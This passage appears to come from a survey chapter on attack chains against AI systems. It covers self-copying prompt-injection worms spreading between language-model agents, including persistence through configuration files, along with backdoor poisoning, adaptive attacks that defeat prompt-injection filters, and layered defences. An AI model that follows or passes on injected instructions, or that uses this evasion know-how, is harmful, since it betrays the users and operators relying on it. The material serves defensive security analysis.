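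The researchers then passed the prompt through 20 assistants in a row. They always included the infected email in the model's input, so this test measured copying and data theft but not retrieval. The success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th assistant and fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails the model received. When they compared models, the rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

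### Infection between agents that work together

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated teams of agents that pass work along a chain. One agent reads an email, PDF or web page, and others summarise, edit or write. The paper compares a self-copying prompt with an ordinary injection, which prompts the first agent to pass on a single instruction.

Self-copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that setting, the ordinary injection rarely got past two agents, while the self-copying one could continue down the chain. When every agent saw the full history, the self-copying prompt's success rate in spreading scams, malicious links and false content was about 14% higher than the ordinary injection's with GPT-4o and about three times as high with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft in longer chains with a full history, the ordinary injection did slightly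 better, probably because copying the prompt gave each agent one more task to get wrong.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weaker model, but it resisted infection better overall than GPT-4o because it often copied the prompt badly or failed to carry out the task. GPT-4o was better at recognising the attack, but when it failed to do so, it copied the prompt more accurately, so a more capable model can be better at spreading the attack.

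Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 by about turn 11. Any infection that multiplies needs only a few extra turns to reach five times as many agents, so these times alone don't show that the spread is more efficient in larger towns, as Lee and Tiwari claim.

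The infection also had to stay in the agents' memories. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, selected partly by an importance score from a language model. The successful prompt manipulated this score and received 10 out of 10. Without the manipulation, it received about 2, and the infection died out after three turns.

### Spread through a shared image

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an altered picture instead of text. They simulated agents based on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads text and images, and gave each agent an album of pictures. In every round, half the agents each chose a picture from their album and asked another agent about it, and that agent saved the picture in its own album.

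The researchers altered one picture so that an agent would choose it whatever the topic, and both agents would then produce a harmful sentence. The test started with one infected album among 256 agents. By round 8, 23% of the agents had produced the sentence, rising to 94% by round 16 and nearly all by round 24. Ordinary text injections infected no agents in this test.

Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that infecting one agent is sufficient, but they started their million-agent simulation with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation. Nearly all the agents were infected before round 32. By the researchers' formula, starting from one album would have taken at least 14 more rounds, so the shortcut affects how fast the attack spreads more than its likely result.

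### When does an outbreak grow?

If an infected agent reaches *n* others and infects each with probability *p*, the average number it infects is

R = n × p

If a compromised agent reaches 10 others and has a 15% chance of infecting each one, it infects 1.5 on average. Each generation of infections is then, on average, 1.5 times as large as the one before, so the tenth contains about 58 agents. Growth isn't certain, because the first few agents may happen to infect no others. If the chances are independent, about 37% of outbreaks that start from one agent die out.

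Halving the chance to 7.5% gives R = 0.75. An outbreak from one agent then averages

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

infected agents in total. A defence can therefore prevent large outbreaks without stopping every infection, as long as it keeps R below 1.

Gu and colleagues also allow for recovery, which happens when newer pictures push the altered one out of an album. Let *c* be the share of agents that have the picture, β the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Since half the agents ask questions in each round,

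change in c per round = β × c × (1 − c) / 2 − γ × c

The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, *c* settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% if β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. An infected agent keeps the picture for an average of 1/γ rounds and asks the questions in half of them, so early in an outbreak it infects about β/(2γ) others. This number is R, and it equals 1 when β = 2γ.

### Tests on newer models and real products

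The experiments by Cohen, Lee, Gu and their colleagues were all laboratory simulations with models from 2023 and 2024. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw, the agent that the altered release of Cline installed. They ran several copies on an isolated network, using five newer models. The attack makes an agent add instructions to a configuration file that it reads at the start of every session. The agent then passes the attack on whenever it posts in a shared channel.

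In 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks changed the file, ran the attacker's task and spread to another agent. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The researchers compared three ways of spreading the attack and measured how far it travelled along a chain of up to five further agents.

| What the infected agent passes on | Success, all five models | Success, Minimax-M2.5 | Average distance travelled |
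|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 66% | 4.1 agents |
| A recommendation for an add-on package | 82% | 91% | 4.8 agents |
| The full instructions as text | 55% | 96% | 3.0 agents |

Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent meets five others per cycle, which gives an R of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi-K2.5. They project that an outbreak among 40,000 Minimax agents would approach its peak in seven or eight cycles. The projection assumes that all the agents run the same model and mix at random. The researchers acknowledge that real channels also contain other messages and people who might intervene.

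Their R also covers only one cycle. In 90 tests, no agent removed the instructions during five restarts, so an infected agent could keep infecting others. An agent with an R below 1 per cycle could therefore still cause more than one infection over time.

Microsoft Copilot for Word, a real office product, has a similar weakness. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that someone might use as a source in Copilot. Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new document, which could then infect others. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published his findings without the attack text. The worm spreads only when people reuse infected documents, so it would probably move more slowly than one among agents that message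 each other directly.

Files can also carry an attack between agents. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration attack that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that used stored files to spread between different agent products without human action.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack its other models and uses it to make them more resistant. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found self-copying prompts, which simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such copying.

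### Where the calculation breaks down

People tend to email the same colleagues, so an infected agent's contacts may already be infected. Even with random contacts, an R of 1.5 falls to 1 once a third of the agents are infected, and in a small team this happens sooner. But repeated contact can help the attacker. In the OpenClaw tests, up to two further attempts raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

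Agents that run the same model tend to share its weaknesses. Suppose 15% of attack texts work on every agent and the rest work on none. A compromised agent with 10 contacts then infects 1.5 of them on average, but a text that works infects all 10. An attacker can look for such a text in advance by testing candidates on their own copy of the agent, so a low average success rate offers little protection.

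Copies of the attack can also weaken as they spread. When OpenClaw agents rewrote the instructions, a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion", and later agents were less likely to obey it. If R starts at 1.5 and falls by a fifth with each copy, it drops below 1 by the third generation. Links, add-on packages and pictures don't weaken this way because agents pass them on without rewriting them.

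### Detecting copied text

Cohen and colleagues designed a filter that checks for self-copying prompts by comparing a model's input with its output, since such prompts make the two similar. It detected every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. They report that it also worked on unfamiliar jailbreak text and a different set of emails.

A company that handles 10,000 ordinary messages a day would still get about 150 false alarms, which may be too many for people to check. An attacker who knows about the filter could also tell the model to reword or translate the prompt. These changes might make the copies less effective, but the attacker could avoid that problem by spreading a link instead. A link adds very little repeated text to a message, and uncompromised agents repeat links too.

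### Limiting who can message whom

Reducing an agent's contacts lowers R. If each contact has a 15% chance of infection, limiting an agent to six contacts instead of ten reduces R from 1.5 to 0.9. In Lee and Tiwari's chains, showing each agent only part of the conversation reduced the success of self-copying attacks by about 20%, because one agent that resisted could break the chain.

Such limits may not be enough alone. In projections by Zhang and colleagues that used the average success rate, the outbreak died out only when each agent had one contact per cycle and operators cleaned half the infected agents each cycle. With two or more contacts, it persisted even at that rate of cleaning. Limits on messages also don't stop an attack that travels through shared files, and they can prevent agents from doing work that requires cooperation.

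Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm it can do but doesn't necessarily stop the attack from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the commands that the attacker's task needed, the task never ran, but agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials.

### Marking where a message came from

Lee and Tiwari added the sending agent's name to each message so the recipient could tell it didn't come from the user. This reduced attack success by only 5%. Adding a special symbol throughout agents' messages stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack prompt to it. Using the name and the symbol together stopped all the attacks they tried. But they wrote these attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

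A label helps only if the model gives the labelled text less authority. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents general safety warnings and told them to treat other users' messages as data, which reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 53%. Adding a rule against changing their own configuration files reduced it to 37%.

Warnings were more effective in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading one another. These did not spread among agents that had been explicitly warned about self-spreading ideas. Warnings may work better against open persuasion than against instructions that look like routine setup steps.

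### Using different models

A mixture of models can slow an attack designed for one of them. Replacing some Minimax agents with Kimi agents would reduce the average chance of infection, although even a 40% chance is too high to stop an outbreak if each agent has five new contacts. Using different agent software can also help. The original attack on OpenClaw did not work on Hermes Agent, which loads add-on instructions only when they are needed. A version adapted for Hermes succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw.

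An attacker who knows which models the agents use can prepare an attack that works on all of them. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents used LLaVA and half used another model, InstructBLIP. They designed the altered picture to work on both, and it infected nearly all the agents.

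## How likely is a chain to succeed, and where is it best cut?

A chain succeeds only if every stage in it succeeds, so its chance of success is a product. For three stages,

P(chain) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂)

The vertical bar means "given". P(S₂ | S₁) is the chance that stage 2 works when stage 1 has worked, which may differ from stage 2's overall success rate. If all three factors are 80%, the chain succeeds 51% of the time.

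### What assuming independence hides

Researchers usually test one attack at a time. Multiplying the attacks' individual success rates gives the correct success rate for the whole chain only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

Suppose half the systems an attacker might target are well maintained and half are neglected. Each of three stages works 10% of the time on a well-maintained system and 90% of the time on a neglected one. Averaged over all systems, each stage works half the time, and multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 0.5³ = 12.5% for the whole chain. But the chain works 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time on neglected systems and 0.1% of the time on well-maintained ones. The true average is 36.5%, nearly three times the estimate.

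The error can also go the other way. A heavily altered input may be more likely to fool a model but also more likely to set off a filter in front of it. If the filter stops every input that fools the model, the chain never works, even if each stage often works alone.

### The success rate in *Cascade*

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, describe a chain against a product that combines several language models with ordinary software. The chain disables a component that rewrites users' requests, interferes with a safety filter, and then gets the main model to answer a request it should refuse. For one version, they calculate a success rate of

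0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654

The 0.973 is the reliability of a hardware fault, a figure from earlier work. One 0.82 is the share of 50 harmful prompts that got past the filter once the fault had occurred. The other is the success rate against the main model, which the paper's text gives as 80%. The 0.654 therefore combines rates from separate tests and does not measure how often the whole chain worked.

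Disabling the rewriting component has no reported success rate, so the calculation treats this step as certain to succeed. If it worked half the time, the product of the success rates would fall to 0.33. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the attacker can already run programs on the same hardware as the target.

Even if the three rates were exact and applied to the same prompts, they would not determine how often the chain works, because that also depends on how much the failures overlap. The stages fail on 2.7%, 18% and 18% of attempts. If no attempt fails at more than one stage, the chain succeeds 100 − 2.7 − 18 − 18 = 61.3% of the time. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it succeeds 82% of the time. The failures seem likely to overlap more often than chance would produce, because developers train both the filter and the main model to recognise harmful requests, so a prompt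 the filter blocks may also be one the model refuses. That would put the true rate for these three steps above the 65% expected if the failures were independent.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 50 prompts, the 95% interval around a rate of 82% runs from about 69% to 91%, so the third decimal place in 0.654 has no practical meaning.

### How a stage can raise the attacker's level

An extra stage can make a chain more likely to succeed by making a later stage much easier, even though the stages' probabilities are multiplied and none can exceed 1.

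Banerjee and colleagues divide attackers into three levels. A remote attacker can only send queries and files. A privileged attacker controls part of the system, such as a model, a document store or the tools an agent uses. A hardware attacker can observe or interfere with the machines the system runs on. A successful stage can raise an attacker to a higher level, where other attacks become possible. Their tool searches for attacks that can be combined this way, using a collection that includes 100 known software flaws and attacks from 100 research papers.

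For example, suppose an attempt to steal data works 5% of the time for a remote attacker and 60% of the time for a privileged one. The attacker first tries a stage that gains privileges 30% of the time, and falls back on the remote attack if it fails. The chance of success is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%

The extra stage makes the theft more than four times as likely to succeed. A defender who tests the theft only from outside would measure a 5% success rate and miss most of the risk.

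### Retries

A success rate per attempt can look reassuringly low until the attacker tries again. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Limiting the attacker to three attempts would reduce the chance of success to 27%. This calculation overestimates the chance if the attempts resemble one another, because a filter that stops one will probably stop the rest, and underestimates it if the attacker learns from each failure.

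Some published rates already include retries. In *Cascade*, the attack on the main model could adjust each prompt up to 1,000 times, so 0.82 is the share of prompts for which it succeeded within that limit. The tool that builds chains also retries. It passes failed attempts back to a language model, which chooses another attack, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of time, so its success rate depends on how long it may run.

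An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they can keep their progress. Suppose each of three stages works 10% of the time. If the attacker gets 20 tries at each stage and never has to repeat one that has worked, they have about an 88% chance of passing each stage and a 68% chance of passing all three. An attacker who has to start again after every failure succeeds in only 0.1% of runs, so even 60 runs give them only about a 6% chance. A defender can therefore make a chain much less likely to succeed by making progress expire, for example by clearing an agent's stored text between tasks or replacing credentials often.

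### Feedback

An attacker who can tell which stage failed needs far fewer tries to find a working chain. Suppose each of three stages has 100 options, only one of which works. If the attacker sees only whether the whole chain succeeded, they may have to try 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations. If they can check each stage separately, they need at most 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries.

Partial feedback also helps the attacker, who needs at most 100² + 100 = 10,100 tries if they can tell when the first two stages have both worked. Researchers have found that layered safeguards on language models that stop attacks on every layer at once can still fail against staged attacks.

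Developers can withhold some feedback from attackers by returning the same refusal whichever safeguard stopped the request. This takes little effort, but it makes genuine errors harder for users to understand, and differences in response time may still reveal which safeguard acted. Identical refusals don't help against an attacker who can test each stage on their own copy of the system.

### Mapping the routes

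Most real systems offer an attacker several routes, and scoring each attack separately doesn't show how the attacks connect. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) estimates the risk of each attack on a given machine-learning system from how feasible the attack is, its success rates in published research and the harm it could do. This helps an owner rank separate attacks, but an attack with a low score may still matter if it supplies what a more harmful one needs.

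An *attack graph* shows these connections, with points for the positions an attacker can reach and arrows for the stages that lead from one position to another. Shapira and colleagues mention earlier work that used such graphs to measure weaknesses in conventional computer systems.

Suppose an assistant reads emails and web pages into the same context, the text the model works from, and can send information out by email or web request. An attacker who wants to steal data then has four routes, one for each pairing of entry and exit, and all of them pass through the shared context.

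A cut is a set of stages whose removal blocks every known route. This graph has three minimal cuts, meaning cuts with no unnecessary stage: both entries, both exits, or the single stage at which the model follows an instruction in the shared context. Incoming and outgoing emails do not form a cut, because the attacker can still enter through a web page and exit through a web request.

Real safeguards rarely block a stage completely, so each safeguard in the table reduces the success rate of the stage it protects by 90%. Without safeguards, each entry works 50% of the time, the model follows the instruction 20% of the time, and each exit works 80% of the time. The attacker tries both entries and both exits, and all these chances are independent.

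| Stages protected | Would blocking them fully be a cut? | Chain's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 14.4% |
| One exit | No | 12.2% |
| One entry | No | 10.1% |
| One entry and one exit | No | 8.6% |
| Both exits | Yes | 2.3% |
| Both entries | Yes | 1.9% |
| The model following the instruction | Yes | 1.4% |

Two safeguards at the same end of the graph reduce the risk far more than one at each end. A 90% reduction may be hardest to achieve at the single middle stage, which looks like the best place for a safeguard, because developers have no reliable way to stop a model from following injected instructions.

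A cut is also guaranteed to cover only the routes that someone has mapped. If the company connects the assistant to a calendar, outsiders gain a third entry, so protecting the original two is no longer enough, although the cut at the exits still works.

### The case for stopping a chain early

The best-known argument for early defence comes from conventional computer security. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) made it in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which divides an intrusion into seven stages, from researching the target to acting on the intruder's goal. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, which faced intruders who kept returning. Their argument has five main premises.

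1. An intruder has to complete every stage to reach the goal.
2. Blocking any one stage therefore stops the attempt.
3. Intruders reuse tools, addresses and methods because replacing everything each time would be too expensive.
4. Defenders who study one attempt can therefore recognise parts of the next, even if other parts are new.
5. Stopping an attempt before the break-in prevents harm that a later response may not be able to undo.

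They conclude that defenders should detect and block attacks at earlier stages, and also have safeguards at every later stage so that an intruder has to change the whole operation to succeed.

One company's defenders describe three malicious emails it received in March 2009. The first two, sent a day apart, used the same flaw in a document reader and the same hidden program. The third arrived almost three weeks later with a new sender, a new subject and a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. The company still blocked it, because the intruder had reused an internet address and the hidden program. Reuse can therefore expose an otherwise new attack, but this case can't show how often that happens, because the defenders chose it to illustrate their method.

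Hutchins and colleagues also recommend studying failed attempts. If a filter blocks an email because it recognises the sender, the attachment may still contain an unknown attack, and the next copy could come from a different address. SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns* explains that analysts who find an intrusion late have to work backwards through the many stages that have already succeeded.

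HiddenLayer's *The Machine Learning Adversary Lifecycle* applies the argument to machine learning, claiming that disrupting an attack early is "typically cheaper and simpler". It gives no data to support this, and HiddenLayer sells protection for machine-learning models.

Some of the premises are weaker for attacks on machine learning. Blocking a stage stops the attempt only if there is no other route, and some stages, such as property inference before attribute inference, are helpful but not required. Attackers may also reuse parts of an attack less often, because they can have a language model write a new injected prompt in seconds. Other parts, such as an established account for publishing poisoned models, take longer to replace.

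The fifth premise is strongest when an early stage gives the attacker knowledge. An attacker who has copied a model can search for adversarial examples offline, and the owner may see nothing until the attacker uses one on the original model.

### Weak signals and false alarms

Early stages, such as emailing a planted instruction or querying a model to copy it, often look like ordinary use. Later stages, such as sending private files to an unfamiliar address, are usually easier to recognise.

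Attacks are rare, so even an accurate early filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million messages a day, ten of which contain an injected instruction. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages will flag about 10 malicious messages and 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

Suppose that without the filter, two of the ten attacks reach the stage of trying to send private data to an unfamiliar address. Ordinary work produces 1,000 similar requests a day. A check on these requests catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary requests, which gives about 12 alarms a day. About 15% of those alarms are real. The check achieves this despite being less accurate than the filter because it examines far fewer ordinary events.

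Defenders can also combine the signals by raising an alarm only when the system has flagged both the message and the later request. False alarms then fall to 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day. The system still catches about 1.8 attacks a day, so about 95% of alarms are real. This calculation also assumes independence. An innocent but unusual message may well lead to an unusual request, and false alarms would then be more common.

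Each new source of documents, messages or add-ons also gives an attacker another way in. If an agent has ten entries and the safeguard on each stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who tries them all gets in 40% of the time. With equally good safeguards on only two exits, an attacker who reaches both gets data out less than 10% of the time.

### When a late cut is better

The best place to cut the chain depends on how much each safeguard disrupts ordinary users, how many attacks it misses, and how much harm an attack does before a late safeguard stops it. Suppose each wrongly blocked message in the example costs the company $1, each needless check of an outgoing request costs $5, and cleaning up an attack that reaches the late check costs $500. The table gives the expected daily cost.

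| Safeguard | If each theft costs $20,000 | If each theft costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early filter | $10,400 | $14,000 |
| Late check | $5,050 | $41,050 |
| Both | $10,100 | $10,460 |

The late check is cheaper when a theft costs less than about $50,000. Above that, the thefts it misses cost more than the early filter's false alarms. The early filter's cost comes mostly from blocking good messages, so a filter that only labelled suspicious messages might be worth using even when a theft costs little.

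Cutting a chain late makes sense when the harm comes at the end, several routes lead to the same few exits, and the final action is easy to recognise. Data theft through an agent often meets these conditions. The last part of the attack on the coding assistant Cline also met them, and replacing the right credential would have stopped that part.

Cutting a chain late is a poor choice if an earlier stage already does harm. If a company wants to keep its model secret, blocking adversarial examples doesn't help once someone has copied the model. In a worm, each infected agent can spread the attack before any of them steals data, so blocking the theft doesn't remove the infection.

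MITRE (2012) describes early and late defence as complementary. Defenders can act in the early stages before an intruder has a foothold, and in later stages they can detect the intrusion, respond, and protect the most important assets. This view seems more useful than a general rule favouring early defence, because the best place for the next safeguard depends on which ones are already present.

### Can closing one link widen another?

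A defence that makes one attack harder can make another easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six methods of training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples. All six made it easier to infer whether a picture was in the training data.

On CIFAR-10, the membership attack was right 57.43% of the time against an ordinary model and 75.67% of the time against one trained on adversarial examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Song and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as twice the gain in accuracy over guessing, so the advantage rose from 14.9% to 51.3%, a factor of about 3.5. The largest increase across their datasets was a factor of 4.5.

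The defence leaks this information because it works much better on the pictures used in training. Under attack, the adversarially trained model classified 96.08% of training pictures correctly but only 46.61% of unseen ones. An attacker could alter a picture slightly and guess that it was in the training data if the model still classified it correctly. This method would be right for 96.08% of training pictures and 53.39% of others, or about 75% on average, which is nearly as accurate as the measured attack. Song and colleagues add that this kind of training also increases each training picture's influence on the model.

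As with other membership attacks, these average accuracies don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

Adversarial training can also make a model easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied classifiers of photographed house numbers by sending them unrelated photographs and training the copies on the probabilities the classifiers returned. The table gives the copies' accuracy on house numbers. The last column shows the best result from eight adversarially trained targets, so the difference looks larger than it would for a typical target.

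| Queries | Copy of the ordinary model | Best copy of an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 78.1% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 86.8% |

The gap narrows with more queries, and at 50,000 queries the copy of one adversarially trained model was slightly worse than the copy of the ordinary model. Across all tests, Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the accuracy with less than three quarters of the queries. The results need an independent check because two of the adversarially trained models have identical figures at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a transcription error.

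A defence that makes a model easier to copy can still make the whole chain less likely to succeed. If it multiplies one stage's success rate by *a* and another's by *b*, the chain becomes less likely to succeed when *a* × *b* is below 1. For example, if adversarial training makes copying 1.2 times as successful, it still weakens an attack that copies a model and then fools it, as long as it cuts the success rate of the second stage by more than a sixth. If the training stops nearly all transferred examples, as it did in one of Papernot and colleagues' tests on digits, better copying helps this attacker little. But the defence does help an attacker who only wants the copy.

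Newer results show that the effect depends on the data. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) copied adversarially trained models on four datasets. On images of faces, stronger adversarial training raised the agreement between copy and target from 88% to nearly 100%, but the proportion of those matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. The target itself also became less accurate. Such a copy is less useful to an attacker who wants to steal a good model, though it may still help one who wants to fool the target. On census records, agreement rose only from about 95% to 98%, and the matching answers stayed about as accurate.

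Waheed and colleagues found no consistent effect of adversarial training on attribute inference. The attacker's accuracy changed by only about 2 percentage points on the census records. On faces, accuracy in inferring race rose at some training strengths and accuracy in inferring sex fell slightly, with large variation between runs.

An earlier survey by Duddu and colleagues, *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, proposes overfitting and memorisation as the two main causes of defences' side effects. *Overfitting* is the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. *Memorisation* is how much more likely the model is to classify a record correctly because that record was in its training data. A defence that changes either one also changes the chances of success for other attacks that depend on it.

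Under this explanation, differential privacy has roughly the opposite side effect from adversarial training. It makes training records harder to distinguish from other records but tends to leave them closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change can fool the model. Duddu and colleagues used the explanation to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and found both in experiments. They still call it a conjecture, and Waheed and colleagues' mixed results suggest that it can't replace testing a particular model.

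Side effects can also help the defender. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model that they had adapted to classify the sentiment of short texts. They trained it on 67,349 records and tried two defences. These were differential privacy, which is not designed to stop backdoors, and ONION, a filter designed to remove the trigger word from both the training data and later inputs.

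| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | With differential privacy (ε = 1) | With the trigger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Differential privacy almost eliminated the backdoor when the attacker had planted 67 records, but did almost nothing against 3,367. It limits each record's influence, so an attacker can overcome it by adding more records. It also reduced the model's accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The filter, which looks for out-of-place words, reduced accuracy by about 2 points and worked regardless of the number of poisoned records, because it removed the trigger every time. However, the trigger was a meaningless word inserted at random, which this kind of filter is well suited to find. An attacker who knew about the filter would probably choose a trigger that fits naturally into a sentence.

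## Which defences break chains in language-model agents?

A defence can make a stage of an attack on an agent less likely to succeed, or it can remove something the stage needs. For example, a filter that looks for planted instructions makes success less likely, but an instruction that gets past it can do as much harm as before. If the developer instead removes the agent's ability to send email, a planted instruction may still mislead the model, but the agent can't email anything to the attacker.

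Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* for removing the conditions an attack needs, because filters and training can't guarantee that it will fail. They write that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

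### The cost of protecting each stage

Brodt and colleagues matched 21 kinds of defence to the stages of their kill chain and rated the burden each one imposes. The table shows ten of these defences. A high usability burden means the defence restricts what the agent can do, while a medium burden means extra steps, delays or less flexibility.

| Stage | Defence | Cost in usability | Work to install | Upkeep |
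|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Filter for injected prompts | Low | Low | High |
| Initial access | Plan fixed in advance | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Initial access | Separate models for instructions and data | High | High | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | Training on attacks | Low | High | High |
| Privilege escalation | Marking which text is trusted | Low | Low | Low |
| Persistence | User's approval before saving to memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
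| Persistence | Regular memory resets | High | High | Low |
| Lateral movement | Only the tools needed for the current step | Medium | High | Medium |
| Action on the objective | Checking each action against the authorised task | Low | Medium | Low |
| Action on the objective | Running actions in an isolated environment | High | High | Low |

Filters and training need the most upkeep because attackers keep finding new wordings, while a fixed plan needs little because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

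Brodt and colleagues conclude from only a few cases that every preventive measure significantly reduces usability. They class just two measures as purely preventive, separate models and isolated environments, and rate the loss of usability as high for both. A third, a set of rules that blocks forbidden actions, can be preventive if the rules are strict, and its loss of usability ranges from low to high.

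They found no defence against reconnaissance and only three each against lateral movement and remote control. Limiting permissions probably helps against reconnaissance too, because an agent with access to few files and tools has little to report.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of each defence's cost, not its effectiveness. Marking trusted text has a low cost rating in the table, but it works poorly against an attacker who prepares for it.

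### Adaptive attacks on filters and training

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. The researchers' programs tried an attack text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

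The table gives results for seven defences against prompt injection.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Checks text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Checks text with a separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |

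Some of these defences had looked far stronger under fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompt-based defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to use the same tools again. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

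These attackers had a large computing budget, and the attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. A real attacker might lack these advantages. On a selected set of tests, the contest participants as a group beat every defence, though each participant may not have, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The figures show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but they don't measure how often attacks on ordinary users succeed.

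The tests also didn't cover long chains. Those on agents started with a planted instruction and ended with an unwanted use of a tool, which covers entry and action within one session. Other tests measured only whether a model answered a harmful request or printed a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues didn't test whether an attack persisted into later sessions or spread to other agents.

They still consider filters useful for blocking simple attacks. But their adaptive attacks got past several stacked filters, so a developer shouldn't assume that each extra filter removes most of the remaining risk.

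When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). He described overlapping safeguards, training that rewards a model for ignoring malicious instructions, and a system for responding quickly to new attacks. Willison welcomed the rapid response but objected that a safeguard which stops 99% of attacks still fails, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

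### Planning before reading untrusted text

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Dana the file she asks for in her latest email." An ordinary agent decides what to do after reading the email, so an instruction planted in it could make the agent search for passwords and send them to a stranger. The attacker could be Dana, someone who has taken over her account, or someone who wrote text that she forwarded.

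*Plan-then-execute*, one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, changes the order of work.

1. The agent reads only the user's request and writes a plan: open Dana's latest email, find the file it names, and send that file to Dana's address in the user's contacts.
2. The system fixes the plan.
3. The agent opens the email and carries out the plan. The email can supply the name of the file, but it can't add a step or a recipient.

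The assistant can no longer search for passwords unless that search was already part of the plan. But the planted text can still change the details of a permitted step, such as which file is sent or the message that goes with it. The assistant could then send a confidential file instead of the one Dana wants. If the user had asked the assistant to send the file to whatever address the email gives, the attacker could also choose the recipient.

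The protection therefore depends on how narrow the permitted steps are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only find and move files. An attacker could still have it find sensitive files and move them to a public folder.

A fixed plan also doesn't stop delayed instructions like the one in the calendar attack on Google Assistant, because the agent writes its next plan with the planted text still in its context.

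### Keeping data apart from control

In 2023, Willison proposed a design that uses two language models and ordinary software to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

1. The planning model sees the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees the email.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the name of the file.
3. The software stores that name under a label, such as FILE_1.
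4. The planning model asks the software to send FILE_1 to Dana. It never sees what the label stands for.
5. The software replaces the label with the real name and sends the file.

If the software also keeps the email out of the planning model's context in later turns, a delayed instruction can't reach that model either. But the second model can still follow the injected instruction and return the wrong file name, which the software will then use.

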